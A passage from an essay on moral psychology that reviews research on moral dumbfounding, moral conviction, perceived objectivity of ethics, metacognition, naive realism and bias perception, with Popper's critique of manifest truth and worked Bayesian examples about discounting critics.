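In the original dumbfounding study, Haidt and two colleagues interviewed only 31 students at the University of Virginia, arguing against each reason they gave for condemning Julie and Mark. The share of students who said that what the pair did was OK rose from 20 per cent to 32 per cent, so 68 per cent still objected at the end. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that these students had a good reason to object, which was that they didn't believe the pair would be fine.

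Royzman and his colleagues first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83), but not that the sex would leave the relationship unharmed (25) or that it would have no bad consequences for the two of them or people close to them (20).

The researchers then gave 28 other students an interview modelled on Haidt's. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their minds. Fifteen accepted the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 said at the end that they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under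 pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object, because they accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Fourteen students met both conditions. Four of them had condemned the siblings, and after interviews only one still condemned them without being able or willing to resolve the contradiction. The rate of dumbfounding was therefore 1 in 53, compared with the two-thirds Haidt reported.

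This seems too strict a test. It counts anyone who thinks that norm-breaking is inherently wrong as having a reason, even if "it's inherently wrong" is all that person can say. It also doesn't show that the reasons came first. Royzman and his colleagues accept that people quickly infer harm when they think something is wrong, so some students may have doubted the happy ending because they already felt that incest was wrong, much as Haidt would predict. But Haidt also says that the verdict begins with a flash of revulsion, and the students' level of disgust did not predict their verdicts once the researchers controlled for whether they believed the relationship would survive.

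So people usually have more reasons than a dumbfounding interview brings out, but it is unclear how often those reasons produced the verdict. Haidt raises the same question about abortion. People who oppose it tend to believe that life begins at conception, but they may have adopted that belief afterwards to support a gut feeling, rather than opposing abortion because of it. Owen, who shares the belief, would say it is why he opposes abortion, but if people are as bad at identifying the causes of their own reactions as Nisbett and Schachter's volunteers were, he may not know.

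### How psychologists measure moral conviction

A reaction to one story lasts a few minutes, but Judith and Owen have held their views for years. To study lasting attitudes, psychologists need to know which ones people hold as moral convictions, and they have often decided this themselves. In one study of the 2004 American presidential election, for example, researchers assumed that abortion and gay marriage were moral issues and the Iraq war was not.

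Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, measures moral conviction by asking participants about it. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual questions: how far a person's feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", and how far they rest on moral principles or on fundamental questions of right and wrong. People answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Each question covers one issue, because someone may feel this way about guns and not about taxes. The questions don't measure how certain or important the attitude is, since a person can hold a strong attitude that isn't a moral one.

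Skitka distinguishes moral convictions from preferences and conventions. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, Novak and Skitka (2025) illustrate the difference with people who want their state to legalise marijuana. One wants this because they enjoy smoking it (a preference), and another because many other states have already legalised it (a convention). A third holds the view as a moral conviction, and Novak and Skitka write that its rightness is as apparent to this person as the idea that 2 + 2 = 4.

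In 2020 Morgan and Skitka tested whether people experience their moral convictions as facts. In three studies, they asked people about 21 issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Skitka and colleagues report that the stronger people's moral conviction about an issue was, the more they regarded their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid for all times, places and cultures (0.44). Both links remained after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

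These correlations are substantial for psychology, but squaring them shows that moral conviction shares only a quarter of its variation with perceived objectivity and about a fifth with universality. Many people must therefore feel strongly that an issue is a moral one without regarding their own position as a fact. A doctor might resign over assisted dying, for example, but think that colleagues who disagree with her might be right. The correlations also can't show whether conviction makes a belief seem factual or the other way round.

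Novak and Skitka suggest why people might be reluctant to examine a conviction. In three studies of nearly a thousand people in the United States and India, participants held an attitude with more moral conviction the more they thought it expressed who they were as individuals. Thinking it expressed their group membership made no separate difference. For someone like Judith, giving up her view of farming might feel like becoming a different person, which could make her reluctant to test that view by talking to a farmer.

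### Facts, manners and matters of taste

Asking people outright whether morality is objective doesn't work well, because they understand the question in so many ways. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked less directly. They gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements and asked how much they agreed with each one and whether it was true, false or an opinion. Then they picked out statements on which the student had a firm view and said that an earlier participant firmly disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that their own view might be mistaken.

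Goodwin and Darley combined the two sets of answers into a score from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 for calling a statement true and thinking that somebody had to be mistaken about it, and 1 for calling it an opinion and thinking that neither person had to be mistaken. In a second experiment, with 76 students, they replaced the question about truth and opinion with a clearer question about whether there could be a correct answer.

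| Kind of statement | Example | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | Wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong behaviour | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 1.34 | 1.43 |

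The students treated the ethical statements almost like facts. Strong agreement alone doesn't explain this, because they also agreed strongly with many of the statements about taste and still called them opinions.

Somebody who thinks that an ethical question has a true answer can respond to disagreement by concluding that the other person is wrong or by admitting that he might be wrong himself. Both responses earned the top score. According to the footnotes, students gave 157 top-scoring answers about ethics over the two experiments. In 156 of them, they said that the other person was surely mistaken, and only one student admitted that he might be wrong himself. Most of the statements were about robbing banks or cheating in a lifeguard exam, though, so the students' certainty is understandable.

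They were much less sure on contested questions. On average they leaned towards agreeing that abortion is permissible in the first three months, but 92 per cent of those in the first experiment called this statement an opinion, and only 2 per cent called it true. The pattern was nearly the same for stem cell research and assisted dying. Only 13 of the 50 students in that experiment put all the ethical statements they rated in the same category.

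Goodwin and Darley also asked what supported the students' moral beliefs. Students who said that God had ordained their beliefs treated ethics as more objective in all three experiments. Those who said that their beliefs were self-evident did not do so in the first two experiments, although in the third they treated abortion as a more objective matter. People can apparently call a belief self-evident without thinking that everyone who rejects it is mistaken.

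In a later review, *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs*, Goodwin and Darley (2009) conclude that naive realism explains only part of this. If people simply took all their own views for facts, they wouldn't call so many of them opinions. The review also describes how students responded when told that somebody saw nothing wrong with robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. One who regarded the matter as objective wrote that the person "obviously has no values", while a less objectivist student wrote that the person might be a hedonist and tried to work out what a hedonist would think. The objectivists were also less likely to say they could ever give up their belief.

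Goodwin wondered whether some people don't think of alternatives, and tested this with a puzzle. Five blocks stand in a stack. The second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Is there definitely a green block directly on top of one that isn't green? The answer is yes, but to find it one has to consider both possibilities for the third block, whose colour is unknown. If it is green, it sits on the fourth block, which isn't. If it isn't green, the green second block sits on it. Students who solved the puzzle tended to treat ethical beliefs as less objective than other students did (a correlation of 0.36), though the two groups didn't differ about taste. In a follow-up with similar puzzles, the link was strong among students told to answer from the gut, and it disappeared among those told to be rational and analytic. Goodwin and Darley hadn't predicted this difference and aren't sure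 why it happened, so the idea is promising but still tentative.

### What agreement adds

A belief also seems more factual when people think others share it. Goodwin and Darley asked participants about 12 moral beliefs and had them guess what percentage of Americans agreed with each. Participants treated the beliefs they thought were most widely shared as the most objective, with a correlation of 0.84 across the beliefs. In later experiments, reported in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012), greater perceived consensus about a moral belief made people regard it as more objective, so the correlation exists not only because people assume that everyone accepts whatever seems objectively true.

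This can be rational. Ayars and Nichols argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* that consensus can be evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone, and their experiments suggest that people use it that way. When nearly everybody who considers a question gives the same answer, one explanation is that there is a single right answer and they have found it. When opinion splits, it's more reasonable to wonder whether there is one.

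But agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views separately and the people counted are representative. If Judith goes by her fellow campaigners, she'll greatly overestimate how many people share their view of farming. People who believe they have simply seen the truth also expect others to agree, as the people who read only half the story about the school did. That expectation may in turn make the belief seem more obvious, which leads them to expect even more agreement. Researchers have found each of these effects in separate studies, but those studies don't show how often the two work together in real life.

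Other findings seem to point the opposite way, because people with strong convictions are hard to sway. Novak and Skitka describe an experiment in which students used computers to discuss the torture of suspected terrorists. Each student gave their view last, after learning that everyone else in the group disagreed with them. Those who had earlier reported stronger moral conviction about the subject resisted the majority more. Agreement may help make a belief seem like a fact, and once the belief has become a conviction, disagreement may do little to undo it. If so, Judith's friends could strengthen her view of farming much more easily than the farmer's friends could weaken it.

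### Do people really think morality is objective?

In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Pölzler and the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright doubt that these studies show what they seem to. They point out that even in Goodwin and Darley's experiments, people often gave answers that didn't fit objectivism. They think most people are pluralists, who treat only some moral questions as having objective answers. Later studies support this. When Wright and her colleagues let participants decide which statements were moral, the share who treated a given statement as objective ranged from 5 to 85 per cent. In other studies, people were more relativist when the two sides in a disagreement came from different cultures. Moss et al. (2025) also describe ordinary moral thinking as pluralistic.

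Pölzler and Wright's deeper worry is that the questions may not measure belief in objectivity at all. People could easily misread them. Someone who says there is no correct answer about abortion might mean that there is no moral truth, or only that nobody will ever settle the matter. Someone who says "the other person is surely mistaken" could be expressing confidence as easily as a theory about moral truth. One of Goodwin and Darley's participants thought that a person who didn't condemn opening fire in a crowded street might be imagining police officers stopping a criminal, in which case the two didn't disagree about morality. Goodwin and Darley excluded such answers when they could identify them.

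When Pölzler and Wright offered people a fuller set of theories to choose from, 87 per cent of answers to the abstract questions and 92 per cent of answers to the concrete ones were non-objectivist. But these figures depend heavily on how one classifies the theories. Pölzler and Wright counted the view that God's commands make things right or wrong as non-objectivist, because it makes morality depend on what someone thinks, in this case God. A believer who chose that view would hardly agree that morality is a matter of opinion, and believers of this sort were the firmest objectivists in Goodwin and Darley's experiments.

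So psychologists can't say that ordinary people are moral realists, though people can be naive realists without being moral realists. But the evidence for pluralism counts against the idea that people see all their moral beliefs as facts. It suggests looking for naive realism one issue at a time, and Morgan and Skitka's results suggest starting with the issues on which a person has the strongest convictions.

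### Knowing when one might be wrong

Treating moral beliefs as facts would do little harm if people still noticed when they might be wrong. Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition, and they usually measure it with a task unrelated to morality. Participants see many pairs of dot patches on a screen and, for each pair, say which patch has more dots and how confident they are.

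What matters is how well confidence goes with being right. To invent an example, suppose that Anna and Ben each choose correctly in 70 rounds out of 100, and each feel sure in 50 rounds. Anna is right in 45 of the rounds where she feels sure and in 25 of the others. Ben is right in 35 of each. They are equally good at comparing dots and equally confident overall, but Anna's confidence tells her something and Ben's tells him nothing. If both could go back over the rounds in which they felt unsure, Anna would find 25 of her 30 mistakes and Ben only 15 of his. Anna has better metacognitive sensitivity, which means that her confidence tracks more closely whether she is right. (The scores can mislead when one person is simply better at the task, so researchers either adjust the difficulty until everyone performs about equally well or correct for the difference.)

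Nobody could score Judith in this way on ethics without a list of correct moral answers, but researchers can find out whether people with poor insight into their dot-counting also hold their moral and political beliefs differently. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming did this in a 2018 study of people with radical political beliefs. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews this research and reports that people whose confidence tracked their accuracy poorly tended to be more dogmatic about social and political questions. In another study, when such people held a belief with moral conviction, they were especially unlikely to take account of what the rest of the population thought.

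It's surprising that dogmatic people misjudge their own answers about dots, because nobody has an ideology about dots and so loyalty to a cause can't explain it. Perhaps some people are generally worse at noticing their own mistakes, and this affects their politics along with everything else. But the finding is a correlation, and differences in how carefully people do experiments might explain part of it.

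### Paying to find out

People use their confidence to decide whether to check a belief. Decety and colleagues describe a French study in which participants judged whether news headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true. They could then pay a small fee to receive, or to avoid, information that confirmed or debunked the headline. They were more likely to want the information when they felt less confident. But their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so it was a poor guide to which judgments needed checking. Many of them must have passed up the information about headlines they had got wrong.

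This may be the most practical danger in feeling that one has simply seen something. If Judith thinks she already knows what she would find, she has no reason to spend an afternoon reading about the best-run farms. Even if she is honest and unafraid of the evidence, looking will seem to her a waste of time.

Dogmatic people seem to check less even when they feel unsure. In a perceptual task, again with no political content, researchers let participants pay for extra information that would help them choose correctly. Those who scored high on dogmatism were more reluctant to pay, particularly when their confidence was low. In a study of climate change, dogmatic people were also slower to correct mistaken beliefs when they read information that challenged climate scepticism, as were people with high confidence and poor metacognitive sensitivity.

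### When the evidence does arrive

When people can't avoid the evidence, they have to decide what it shows. In a 1979 study that Haidt cites, students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the research that supported their views without much question and searched the rest for faults.

Decety and colleagues report that, in more recent work on moral commitment, researchers in France ran seven online experiments in which 3,570 participants read scientific reports about hiring discrimination in universities. The researchers measured commitment to gender equality with three questions about whether people saw it as a moral imperative and as part of who they were. The more committed people were, the more convincing they found the research, its methods and its results. Their prior beliefs about discrimination didn't fully explain this.

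When the evidence pointed the other way, the more committed participants were also more likely to conclude, wrongly, that it showed discrimination against women. That is a worse error than being generous to a study one likes, because the evidence contradicted their conclusion.

These findings don't show that gender equality is a mistaken cause or that women never face discrimination in hiring. A person can be right about what justice requires and still misread a report, and commitment may have made people attend to a problem that others ignored. The experiments covered a single cause, and the researchers measured commitment without changing it, so the committed participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, Judith should probably worry about how she reads studies of pig welfare, and Owen about how he reads studies of women who have had abortions. When a study seems obviously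 sound or flawed, they could ask what they would think of its methods if the results had come out the other way.

### Which comes first

Most of this evidence about checking is correlational, and Decety and colleagues say the relationship between moral conviction and metacognition is still unclear. Strong convictions might make people less reflective, or people who are bad at noticing their own errors might be drawn to rigid moral beliefs. Each could also reinforce the other, or an unidentified factor could cause both.

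Some findings suggest that how well people judge their own accuracy depends on the subject as well as the person. People's confidence tracked their accuracy less well on factual questions about climate change, a morally charged topic, than it usually did. A person's lifelong weakness at judging their own accuracy can't by itself explain why they do worse on one topic than on others. But the climate questions may differ from the comparison questions in other ways, such as how much people have heard about them from sources they trust.

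If moral conviction makes Judith worse at noticing her own mistakes, she may be excellent at noticing her mistakes about dots and train times but poor at noticing those about pigs, and she could pass every general test of open-mindedness without learning of the problem. If a general weakness came first, we would expect her to have trouble noticing her mistakes about the dots too, and to have had that trouble before she first went to the farm. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to test people before they took up a cause and again some years later.

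## How a naive realist explains disagreement

The farmer looks at his pigs every morning and knows more about them than Judith does. His neighbours think he is a decent man. Judith could conclude that the wrongness of farming pigs is harder to see than she had supposed, but as a naive realist she has ruled that out. She therefore has to explain their disagreement by finding something wrong with the farmer.

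### Popper on manifest truth

In *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, a lecture to the British Academy, Popper (1960) attacked the doctrine that truth is manifest. On this doctrine, truth may be veiled, but once somebody removes the veil, anyone can see it and know that it is the truth. Popper found this idea in both of the rival schools of early modern philosophy. Descartes thought that whatever we see clearly and distinctly must be true, because God would not deceive us. Bacon thought of nature as an open book that nobody with a pure mind could misread.

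If truth is manifest, it is surprising that people make mistakes. Anyone with working eyes and a working mind ought to recognise the truth when it is in front of him, so if he doesn't, something must have interfered. Popper mentions two possibilities. The person may be sinfully refusing to see the truth, or something may have corrupted his mind, such as prejudices he picked up from his education. It is then natural to ask who put the prejudices there and what they stood to gain.

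Popper calls the result the conspiracy theory of ignorance, the view that people are ignorant because some power is working to keep them that way. His best-known example is the Marxist belief that a capitalist press fills workers' heads with false ideas. He points out that before the Marxists, eighteenth-century writers had blamed wicked priests for keeping the people in ignorance, and that Protestants had earlier blamed the Roman Church.

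John Milton, arguing against censorship, asked who had ever known truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". Anyone who believes it never does, and then sees what he thinks is the truth lose, has to conclude that the encounter wasn't free. So even a tolerant person may stop tolerating his opponents after losing an argument, if he tolerated them because he expected to win.

Popper thinks this leads easily to fanaticism. If the truth is there for everyone who wants to see it, "only the most depraved wickedness can refuse to see" it. His last step, from fanaticism to authority, is less obvious. Truth usually isn't manifest, so people who are supposed to have seen it plainly keep needing someone to interpret it. For example, Judith's colleagues may all agree that farming animals is wrong but disagree about keeping bees. If they think such things are plain to see, they can't easily admit that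 the question is hard. Someone has to tell them what the plain truth is, and Popper warns that this person may learn to do so arbitrarily and cynically.

He calls the doctrine "a bad idea inspiring many good ones" because it encouraged people to think for themselves, made modern science possible, and inspired the fight against censorship and the demand for universal education. He thinks the opposite belief, that people can't discern the truth at all, leads to authoritarianism more directly, because those who hold it want a powerful authority to save everyone from their own folly. He also keeps the idea of objective truth, arguing that someone who believes in the rule of law can hardly deny that there are facts, even if judges sometimes get them wrong.

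Popper's argument goes too far in places. Someone who thinks that truth is manifest can explain disagreement without appealing to wickedness, and naive realists usually begin by supposing that the other person hasn't seen the facts. Judith would need a harsher explanation only for people who have been inside a slaughterhouse and still eat bacon. Even then she could blame their upbringing, which nobody chooses and which Popper lists as a source of error.

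Popper also calls the doctrine the basis of almost every kind of fanaticism, but supports this with little more than a few historical examples. But some fanatics believe the truth is hidden from ordinary people and only a prophet or a party can interpret it, so they have no reason to be surprised when decent people fail to see it. Finally, some conspiracies are real. Popper allows that there may have been "a grain of truth" in the conspiracy theory, but he doesn't explain how to tell when there is.

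### The opponents people imagine

Explaining why opponents disagree requires knowing what they think, and people are often badly wrong about that. Robinson and colleagues followed up their study of campus abortion activists by questioning 66 pro-choice and 22 pro-life students in a psychology class. They asked each student what would happen if the courts restricted abortion, and what percentage of each side in the class would agree. All the pro-choice students thought that more women would die from illegal abortions. They guessed that only 25 per cent of the pro-life students would say so, but 82 per cent did. The pro-life students also underestimated the figure for their own side, guessing 41 per cent.

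Some of the gaps between the two sides were real. Of the pro-life students, 57 per cent expected that most unwanted babies would be adopted, compared with 12 per cent of the pro-choice students. Both sides guessed this difference fairly accurately and, if anything, underestimated it.

The researchers then studied reactions to a real crime. In 1986 a group of white people chased Michael Griffith, a young black man, in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York, and a passing car killed him as he tried to escape. At Stanford, 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students read a one-page summary of the case. They rated how strongly they believed statements about it, such as that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into oncoming traffic, or that he had taken cocaine that night. They also guessed how the liberals and conservatives in the study would answer. Robinson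 and colleagues scored the answers from 0, for the views most hostile to Griffith, to 100, for the views most hostile to his pursuers.

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Liberals' guess | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Conservatives' guess | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Neutrals' guess | 74 | 33 | 41 |

Not one of the 20 conservatives was as hostile to Griffith as each group expected the average conservative to be.

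Partisanship alone is hard to accept as the explanation for the error, because the neutral students exaggerated the gap as much as the partisans did. Robinson and colleagues conclude that people in general overestimate how much ideology shapes partisans' beliefs. Like the abortion activists, the students in this study thought that ideology had influenced both sides more than it had influenced them. Many of them seem to have thought that they were almost alone in seeing the truth, whereas Popper's fanatic divides the world into those who see it and those who refuse to.

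These were small samples from one university. Some students may have pictured the most stereotypical conservative when asked about the average one, and some may have been more partisan than their answers suggested. But studies beyond Stanford have found the same pattern. *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) used more than thirty years of national survey data and found that Americans consistently overestimate how polarised their parties are. *Naive Realism in the Unmarried Cohabitation Controversy in the United States* (McCracken and McGlone) found similar exaggeration of the differences between people who approve and disapprove of unmarried couples living together.

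So Judith may be trying to explain a belief the farmer doesn't hold. She asks herself how he can believe that a pig's pain doesn't matter, and she can't think of an innocent answer. He may in fact believe that it matters a good deal and that he spares his pigs most of it. She could argue with that belief, but there would be nothing monstrous about it.

### Why other people look biased

When people do know what their opponents think, they tend to put it down to bias. Emily Pronin, a psychologist at Princeton, reports in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people recognise bias in human judgment, and even overestimate it, except when the bias is their own. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In a 2002 study, Pronin and two colleagues gave Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while denying responsibility for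 failure. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each bias, and on the whole they thought themselves less biased.

Vanity may explain some of this, but Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue that people also use different evidence to judge their own bias and other people's. Judith examines her own thoughts to find out whether she is biased about farming. She finds the memory of the piglets, some arguments and a sincere wish to be fair, but no bias. Biases mostly work outside awareness, so she would probably have found none even if she were biased. She judges the farmer's bias by his circumstances. He lives by selling pigs, and his opinion of farming is exactly what she would expect from someone who does. If he tells her that he has searched his conscience and found nothing wrong, she discounts it as what a pig farmer would say. He judges her by her circumstances too, and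 trusts his own conscience.

Pronin and her colleagues call this mistake the introspection illusion. People who make it can admit to bias in general without ever doubting a particular judgment. Judith may happily admit that she is sometimes biased. But if she noticed that bias was distorting one of her opinions, she would change that opinion, so her current opinions always seem unbiased to her.

Judith's suspicion of the farmer might still be accurate. Pronin and her colleagues describe a study by Epley and Dunning, who asked students to predict whether they and other students would buy flowers to support a campus charity. The students expected self-interest to influence the others a good deal and themselves very little. They were roughly right about the others but wrong about themselves. In a study by Miller and Ratner, however, participants overestimated how much payment would matter to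 blood donors. The farmer's income may therefore be distorting his judgment, but Judith needs more evidence of that than the income itself.

### From suspecting bias to fighting

In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) studied what people do once they think an opponent is biased. In one experiment, described in Psychology in Action's blog post *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Whether the position was moderate or extreme made no significant difference.

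In another experiment, participants said how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Some had read a psychological profile describing the senator as prone to bias, and others one describing the senator as fairly objective. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, for instance by listening carefully to each of the senator's points. But those who had read that the senator was prone to bias preferred it less strongly and were more willing to attack the senator's credibility. Because the researchers controlled which profile people read, this is evidence that seeing bias makes people more combative, and not just that combative people see more bias.

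Combativeness then makes people seem more biased to their opponents. Participants who faced a competitive opponent rather than a cooperative one thought that opponent more biased, were less hopeful of a peaceful settlement, and were more inclined to respond aggressively. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral". In the experiments with the senator, people only said what they would do, so the results don't show how far the spiral goes in a real dispute. A spiral might start if Judith thought the farmer held his view because of his income. Explaining her reasons to him would then look pointless, while shaming him in the local paper might have some effect. The farmer would take the article as evidence that campaigners aren't interested in the truth.

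Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) studied a real dispute in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*. Just before the first Trump–Clinton debate, they asked 870 people what influenced the average supporter of each candidate. People rated three good influences (careful thought, knowledge of facts and history, and concern for the country) and four bad ones (misinformation, propaganda, biased media coverage and self-interest) from 1 to 7. The researchers then subtracted the average for the bad influences from the average for the good ones. Partisans gave their own side a score of +1.24 and the other side −3.00. Undecided voters gave Trump's supporters −1.93 and Clinton's −1.52.

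The partisans' explanations resemble a mild version of Popper's conspiracy theory, because each side mostly thought that somebody had misled the other. Clinton's supporters thought that misinformation and propaganda were the strongest influences on Trump's supporters. Trump's supporters thought that biased media coverage was the strongest influence on Clinton's supporters, closely followed by misinformation. Scholars may be prone to this kind of explanation too. The Living Library's *On conspiracy theories of ignorance*, an extract from an essay, connects Popper's argument with research on misinformation. It accepts that outright fake news exists but considers it relatively rare in Western democracies, and argues that researchers and policy-makers who use broader definitions of misinformation inevitably apply them in a biased way.

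Fewer people attributed disagreement to wickedness. In a second study, Schwalbe and colleagues surveyed 1,715 people two days before the election, and 13.4 per cent of Clinton's supporters and 17.5 per cent of Trump's called the average American on the other side very or extremely evil. Those figures are alarming, but they should have been much higher if Popper were right that only depraved wickedness can explain a refusal to see the truth.

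People who saw a large gap in objectivity between the two sides were also less likely to switch candidates. Schwalbe and colleagues estimate that someone well above average on this measure had about a 1 per cent chance of abandoning their candidate over the next 24 days, compared with 15 per cent for someone well below average. The link remained when the researchers allowed for how strongly people initially supported their candidate and how they rated the character of each side's supporters. The link between the perceived gap and calling opponents evil was weaker. In the second study, participants read a blog post backing one of the candidates. This link disappeared when the researchers allowed for participants' views of the blogger's character, so it may have reflected general dislike.

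The word "illusion" in the study's title could be misunderstood, because the researchers accept that one side in a dispute may have better evidence. A voter who thinks that propaganda has misled the other side could be right, and the scores can't show whether a low opinion of opponents is accurate or prejudiced.

### One critic, two believers

A person can reason correctly about a disagreement and still end up keeping their belief but thinking much less of the person who disagreed. In this invented example, Nadia has just joined Judith's campaign. Nadia's credence (her degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) that farming animals is wrong is 0.6, and Judith's is 0.999. They meet a vet who tells them it isn't wrong.

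Before the vet speaks, both women think there is a 0.8 chance that the vet is sound, in which case she gets such questions right 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise she is corrupt, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she will deny that farming is wrong, whether or not it is. Once she has denied it, they can work out how likely that denial was.

- If farming is wrong: (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.26
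- If farming isn't wrong: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.90

By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each woman should multiply her odds by 0.26/0.90, or about 0.289. Nadia's odds fall from 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4) to 0.43, so her credence falls to 0.43/1.43, or 0.30. Judith's odds fall from 999 to about 289, so her credence is still 0.997.

They also revise their opinion of the vet. For Nadia, the chance that the vet was sound and would deny the claim was 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.336. The chance that the vet would deny it, sound or not, was 0.516. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.65, so Nadia still thinks the vet is probably sound. The same calculation for Judith gives 0.0806/0.2606, or 0.31. She now thinks the vet is probably corrupt, although all she has learned is that the vet disagrees with her.

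Judith hasn't made a mistake so far. If she really had good grounds for a credence of 0.999, it would be sensible to suspect someone who denied the claim, as most of us would suspect a person who saw nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun. But she can easily go wrong next by deciding that the vet's opinion doesn't count because the vet is probably corrupt. The calculation already allowed for possible corruption, and the vet's denial still divided Judith's odds by about three and a half. If she ignores the denial and goes back to 0.999, she is discounting the vet's opinion twice for the same reason.

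That hardly matters with one critic, but it matters a great deal with five. Suppose four more people deny the claim, and Judith thinks whether each is sound or corrupt is independent of the others. Her odds on the claim are then 999 × 0.289⁵, or about 2, so her credence is 0.67. A sixth critic would bring it below a half. Her opinion of the critics also recovers, because their denials look less like a sign of corruption as she begins to doubt the claim. She now gives each of the five a 0.47 chance of being sound. If she had dismissed them one at a time, her credence in the claim would still be 0.999.

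The result is very different if she thinks that the critics stand or fall together, because the same meat industry money, say, has corrupted either all of them or none. If farming is wrong, there are two ways in which every critic might deny it: they are all sound and have all made a mistake, or they are all corrupt. Compared with how likely their denials would be if farming weren't wrong, the chance for *n* critics is

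0.8 × (1/9)ⁿ + 0.2

The first part soon shrinks to almost nothing, but the 0.2 remains, so no number of critics can divide Judith's odds by more than 5. Her odds stay just under 200 and her credence at about 0.995. After five denials, she gives the critics less than half a per cent chance of being sound.

| Starting credence | After one denial | Trust in that critic | After five independent critics | After five critics who share one possible corruption |
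|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |

This is why the conspiracy theory of ignorance protects a belief so well. If the same hidden master controls every critic, the hundredth critic adds almost no evidence to the first. The same effect protects Nadia's belief. Five independent critics would have reduced her credence almost to zero, but if she suspects that the same thing has corrupted all five, she still has a credence of 0.23.

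No evidence, including other people's disagreement, can lower a credence of 1. Someone with that credence gives the claim zero chance of being false, and updating on evidence only multiplies that zero by another number. Few people would put a number on their moral beliefs, but someone who says she can't be mistaken is claiming a credence of 1.

### Honest people who stop listening

Distrust can divide people even when nobody starts out certain or suspects a plot. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) built a computer model of people trying to find out which of two options is better. We can think of them as doctors choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Doctors who favour the new treatment try it and report their results honestly, and everyone uses those results to revise their beliefs. The doctors also benefit from believing the truth,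 because the new treatment works better.

If the doctors all trust one another, they usually end up agreeing. But O'Connor and Weatherall also had them give less weight to results from people whose beliefs were further from their own. The community could then split for good, with one camp convinced by the new treatment and the other sticking to the old. Members of the second camp no longer try the new treatment, so all the evidence that might change their minds comes from people they no longer believe.

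Judith calculates how far to trust the vet from what she already believes, whereas the doctors follow a simple rule of trusting people less the more those people disagree with them. The rule isn't fully rational, because the order in which a doctor hears two reports can change what she ends up believing. If she first hears a report that favors her view, she moves further from the dissenter and then gives the dissenter's report less weight. With Bayes' theorem, the order would make no difference. Still, the rule is probably closer to how people behave than any calculation is.

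The camps can form even over a question that experiments can answer, which is also worrying. No experiment would settle whether farming pigs is wrong, so people who had stopped trusting each other about it would have even less to bring them back together.

Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a forum post, recreates a later model by the same two philosophers, in which agents disbelieve evidence from anyone whose beliefs differ enough from their own. The agents split into factions that disagree about several unrelated questions, even though everyone reports honestly. So if Judith stops believing the farmer about pigs, she may also stop believing him about whether the river has flooded.

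People sometimes even become less likely to believe a claim after hearing it from a source they distrust. *Rational Irrationality* describes a study in which Australians and Americans learned how widely climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Australian supporters of free markets became more likely to accept that humans are causing it, but strong American supporters of unregulated markets became less likely to. The researchers' statistical model suggested that a small number of people actively distrusted climate scientists.

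That can also follow from Bayes' theorem if someone is suspicious enough of her critics. Changing some of the invented figures, suppose Nadia thinks that only one critic in five is sound, and that the corrupt ones deny 90 per cent of truths but only half of falsehoods, because they have more reason to attack a truth. The probability of a denial is then 0.74 if farming is wrong and 0.58 if it isn't, so hearing one should raise her credence that it is wrong from 0.6 to 0.66. She can therefore treat opposition as evidence that she is right.

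### When to discount a critic

Sometimes a conspiracy theory of ignorance is true. Tobacco companies spent decades publicly disputing that smoking causes cancer, even though some of their own scientists had told them it does. Judith also has reason to be suspicious. Several American states have passed laws against undercover filming on farms, though courts have struck some of them down, and it's reasonable to wonder what the laws' supporters didn't want people to see. She would be foolish to give a pork industry press release the same weight as an independent inspector's findings.

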